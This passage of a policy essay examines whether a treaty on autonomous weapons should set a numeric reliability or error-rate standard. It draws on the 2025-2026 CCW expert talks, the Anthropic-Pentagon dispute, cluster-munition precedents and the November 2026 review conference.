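The American delegate said the rules on attacks apply whatever technology carries out the attack. The delegate objected to a draft prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, calling it unclear and a duplicate of existing prohibitions. The United States also rejected "an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", saying the law of war contains no such norm. It proposed that states test weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions, including how they identify and select targets. This would encourage states to measure reliability but wouldn't set a minimum level.

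Russia's delegate also wanted testing to ensure reliability, but said that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning and that Russia couldn't accept the terms without definitions. The delegate asked the experts to delete a paragraph requiring states to have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations, calling it an attempt to interfere in domestic affairs. Russia's demand for definitions is reasonable, and a precise definition of a reliability standard would eventually have to include how much unreliability it allows. Its objection to the paragraph on investigations is harder to defend because, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out, that paragraph let each state choose its own procedure.

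The strongest American and Russian argument is that the law already covers unreliable weapons. In the United Nations transcript of the next meeting, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security explained that the rules on precautions and proportionality assume an attacker can foresee an attack's effects. A commander can't judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without some idea of what the weapon will do. On this reading, a weapon that is too unpredictable is already illegal in some settings.

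That leaves each government to decide what counts as too unpredictable, usually in secret. Ukraine's delegate observed that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no working procedure for the weapons reviews it requires, while some countries outside it do. Blanchard and colleagues also doubt that Article 36's review requirement has enough content to enforce a risk threshold. Defenders of national review can answer that a government's reviewers see classified test data that no foreign inspector would get. But other states cannot check whether those reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

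Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing reliability, classifying the target legally and singling it out. The duty applies to the specific person or object the attacker selects, so a low average error rate can't satisfy it. The rate can still help a commander decide how far to trust an identification.

### What AI developers will allow

Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 was mainly about reliability, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that fully autonomous weapons needed oversight and safeguards that didn't yet exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose.

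Amodei's position is closer to Arkin's than to the ICRC's, because it implies that a sufficiently reliable model, with proper oversight, could be acceptable. He named no error rate, so the Pentagon couldn't know what test result would change Anthropic's mind. An agreed threshold, with agreed conditions and a way to test them, might have turned part of the dispute into an engineering question, but it wouldn't have settled who has the authority to decide.

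The Pentagon can fairly object that a private supplier shouldn't determine how an elected government fights. A supplier can reply that it knows its product's faults and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Both arguments would be easier to judge if the test results were public. Currently, a developer can make claims about its models' reliability without showing the evidence.

Other developers have adopted different policies. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Soon after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends on what the rules require at the time, and the Pentagon writes some of them itself, including Directive 3000.09.

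### Whether a number licenses the harm below it

Opponents of the 2011 cluster munitions protocol feared that a permitted failure rate would make the remaining harm seem acceptable. The same objection applies to autonomous weapons. A government that signed the specimen clause would have to explain to people who lived near the attacks why it tolerates 13 wrong ones in a campaign like the one in Iran. Commanders might also treat the limit as an allowance. A unit that had made two wrong attacks in 5,000 could conclude that it was allowed three more, and take less care.

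The history of bomblets partly supports this fear. The promise of few duds reportedly made British forces in Iraq less careful. The 1 percent dud limit for exports also helped make some sales possible, since American officials could sell the Sensor Fuzed Weapon to Saudi Arabia once they judged that it complied.

In other cases, a limit did restrict governments. Norway extended the moratorium on its own cluster shells after they narrowly failed to meet the national limit. President Biden had to work around the US export limit to send shells to Ukraine, and critics could point out that the official dud rate exceeded it. Without the limit, they could have said only that the shells were unreliable.

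Even without a set number, officials who apply Directive 3000.09 must accept some level of unintended attacks for each weapon, and the public doesn't learn what that level is. The Israeli army reportedly accepted a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. Palestinians could not contest it, and outsiders learned of it months later from a journalist. If the army had published a limit, critics could have opposed it and a court could perhaps have applied it.

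This reply is convincing only if somebody can check the number. The Pentagon's dud rate for the Ukraine shells made them seem safe, but it rests on classified tests, so outsiders couldn't confirm it. An unverifiable limit on autonomous weapons could likewise make them seem safe, and might be worse than no limit.

Careful drafting could also reduce the danger. A treaty could forbid fielding a weapon with an error rate above the limit, and state that a lower rate does not make any particular attack lawful. Commanders would still have to verify each target and call off any attack they realized was aimed at civilians. But people may still read a ban on error rates above the limit as permission for rates below it, as Costa Rica and France both seemed to recognize in 2011. States that see any autonomous attack on people as wrong therefore have a good reason to keep numbers out of a clause about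 people. That reason is weaker for weapons that attack only warships or missiles, which the ICRC itself would permit.

### "Adequately" predictable and reliable

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted rules on reliability without proposing how reliable a weapon must be. Its December 2025 *Rolling text* does not contain the words "reliable" or "predictable". It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also calls on states to test weapons in realistic simulations and to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. All four limits could take numeric form. For example, a commander could set a weapon to make at most three attacks within two hours and check the setting without knowing the weapon's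 error rate.

Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants in the talks complained in January that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. The wording returned in the July 2026 draft. According to the ICRC, that draft required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft also dropped the December text's limit on targets, which the ICRC wants to restore in a stricter form.

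The chair of the talks then suggested removing "adequately" as too ambiguous and extending the requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects. Türkiye's delegate objected in the September discussion that "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". The delegate said that without a qualifier, the text might require a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported France's proposal to insert "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain also asked for "sufficiently".

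Türkiye is right that no weapon can be perfectly predictable, but "adequately" leaves the threshold unstated. An army that calls a weapon adequately predictable must have accepted some rate of failure. Read literally, the chair's version would forbid every weapon. Governments wouldn't accept that, so in practice each would add its own qualifier. A number would solve the drafting problem, but negotiators would have to defend the figure they chose.

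Pakistan's delegate explained most clearly why the terms matter. Predictability lets people anticipate what the system will do, and reliability means that it does so consistently. Traceability and explainability let investigators establish afterward what happened and who was responsible. Pakistan had resisted new restrictions on cluster munitions in 2007, so its support suggests that a reliability rule for autonomous weapons appeals to more than just the states that favored those restrictions.

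Several speakers tried to make the terms more specific. The speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute suggested requiring states to keep operational logs, which would help investigators and could provide the total number of attacks needed to calculate an error rate. The United Arab Emirates wanted tests to reflect the conditions in which an army expects to use the weapon. Britain noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

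None of these states proposed a figure, nor did the United States, Russia or the ICRC, and no other state appears to have done so at any point in the talks. Supporters of a treaty already face opposition to the words "predictable" and "reliable", so adding a number would give opponents another reason to reject it. Many supporters also belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose members opposed a numeric limit in 2011.

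### The November 2026 review conference

According to the United Nations, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. CCW members then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule, with twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

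On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

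The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Their opposition was sufficient to block the mandate under the consensus rule, which had also stopped the 2011 protocol. The 128 member states instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

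*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots said the outcome would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Switzerland has a point, since the earlier mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a binding text in 2028.

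Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a way around that veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of members agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all countries. A majority is 65 states, well below the 98 in the group's count. The conference could discuss a reliability standard in detail, but the resulting treaty couldn't bind the United States, Russia or any other state that refused to join it.
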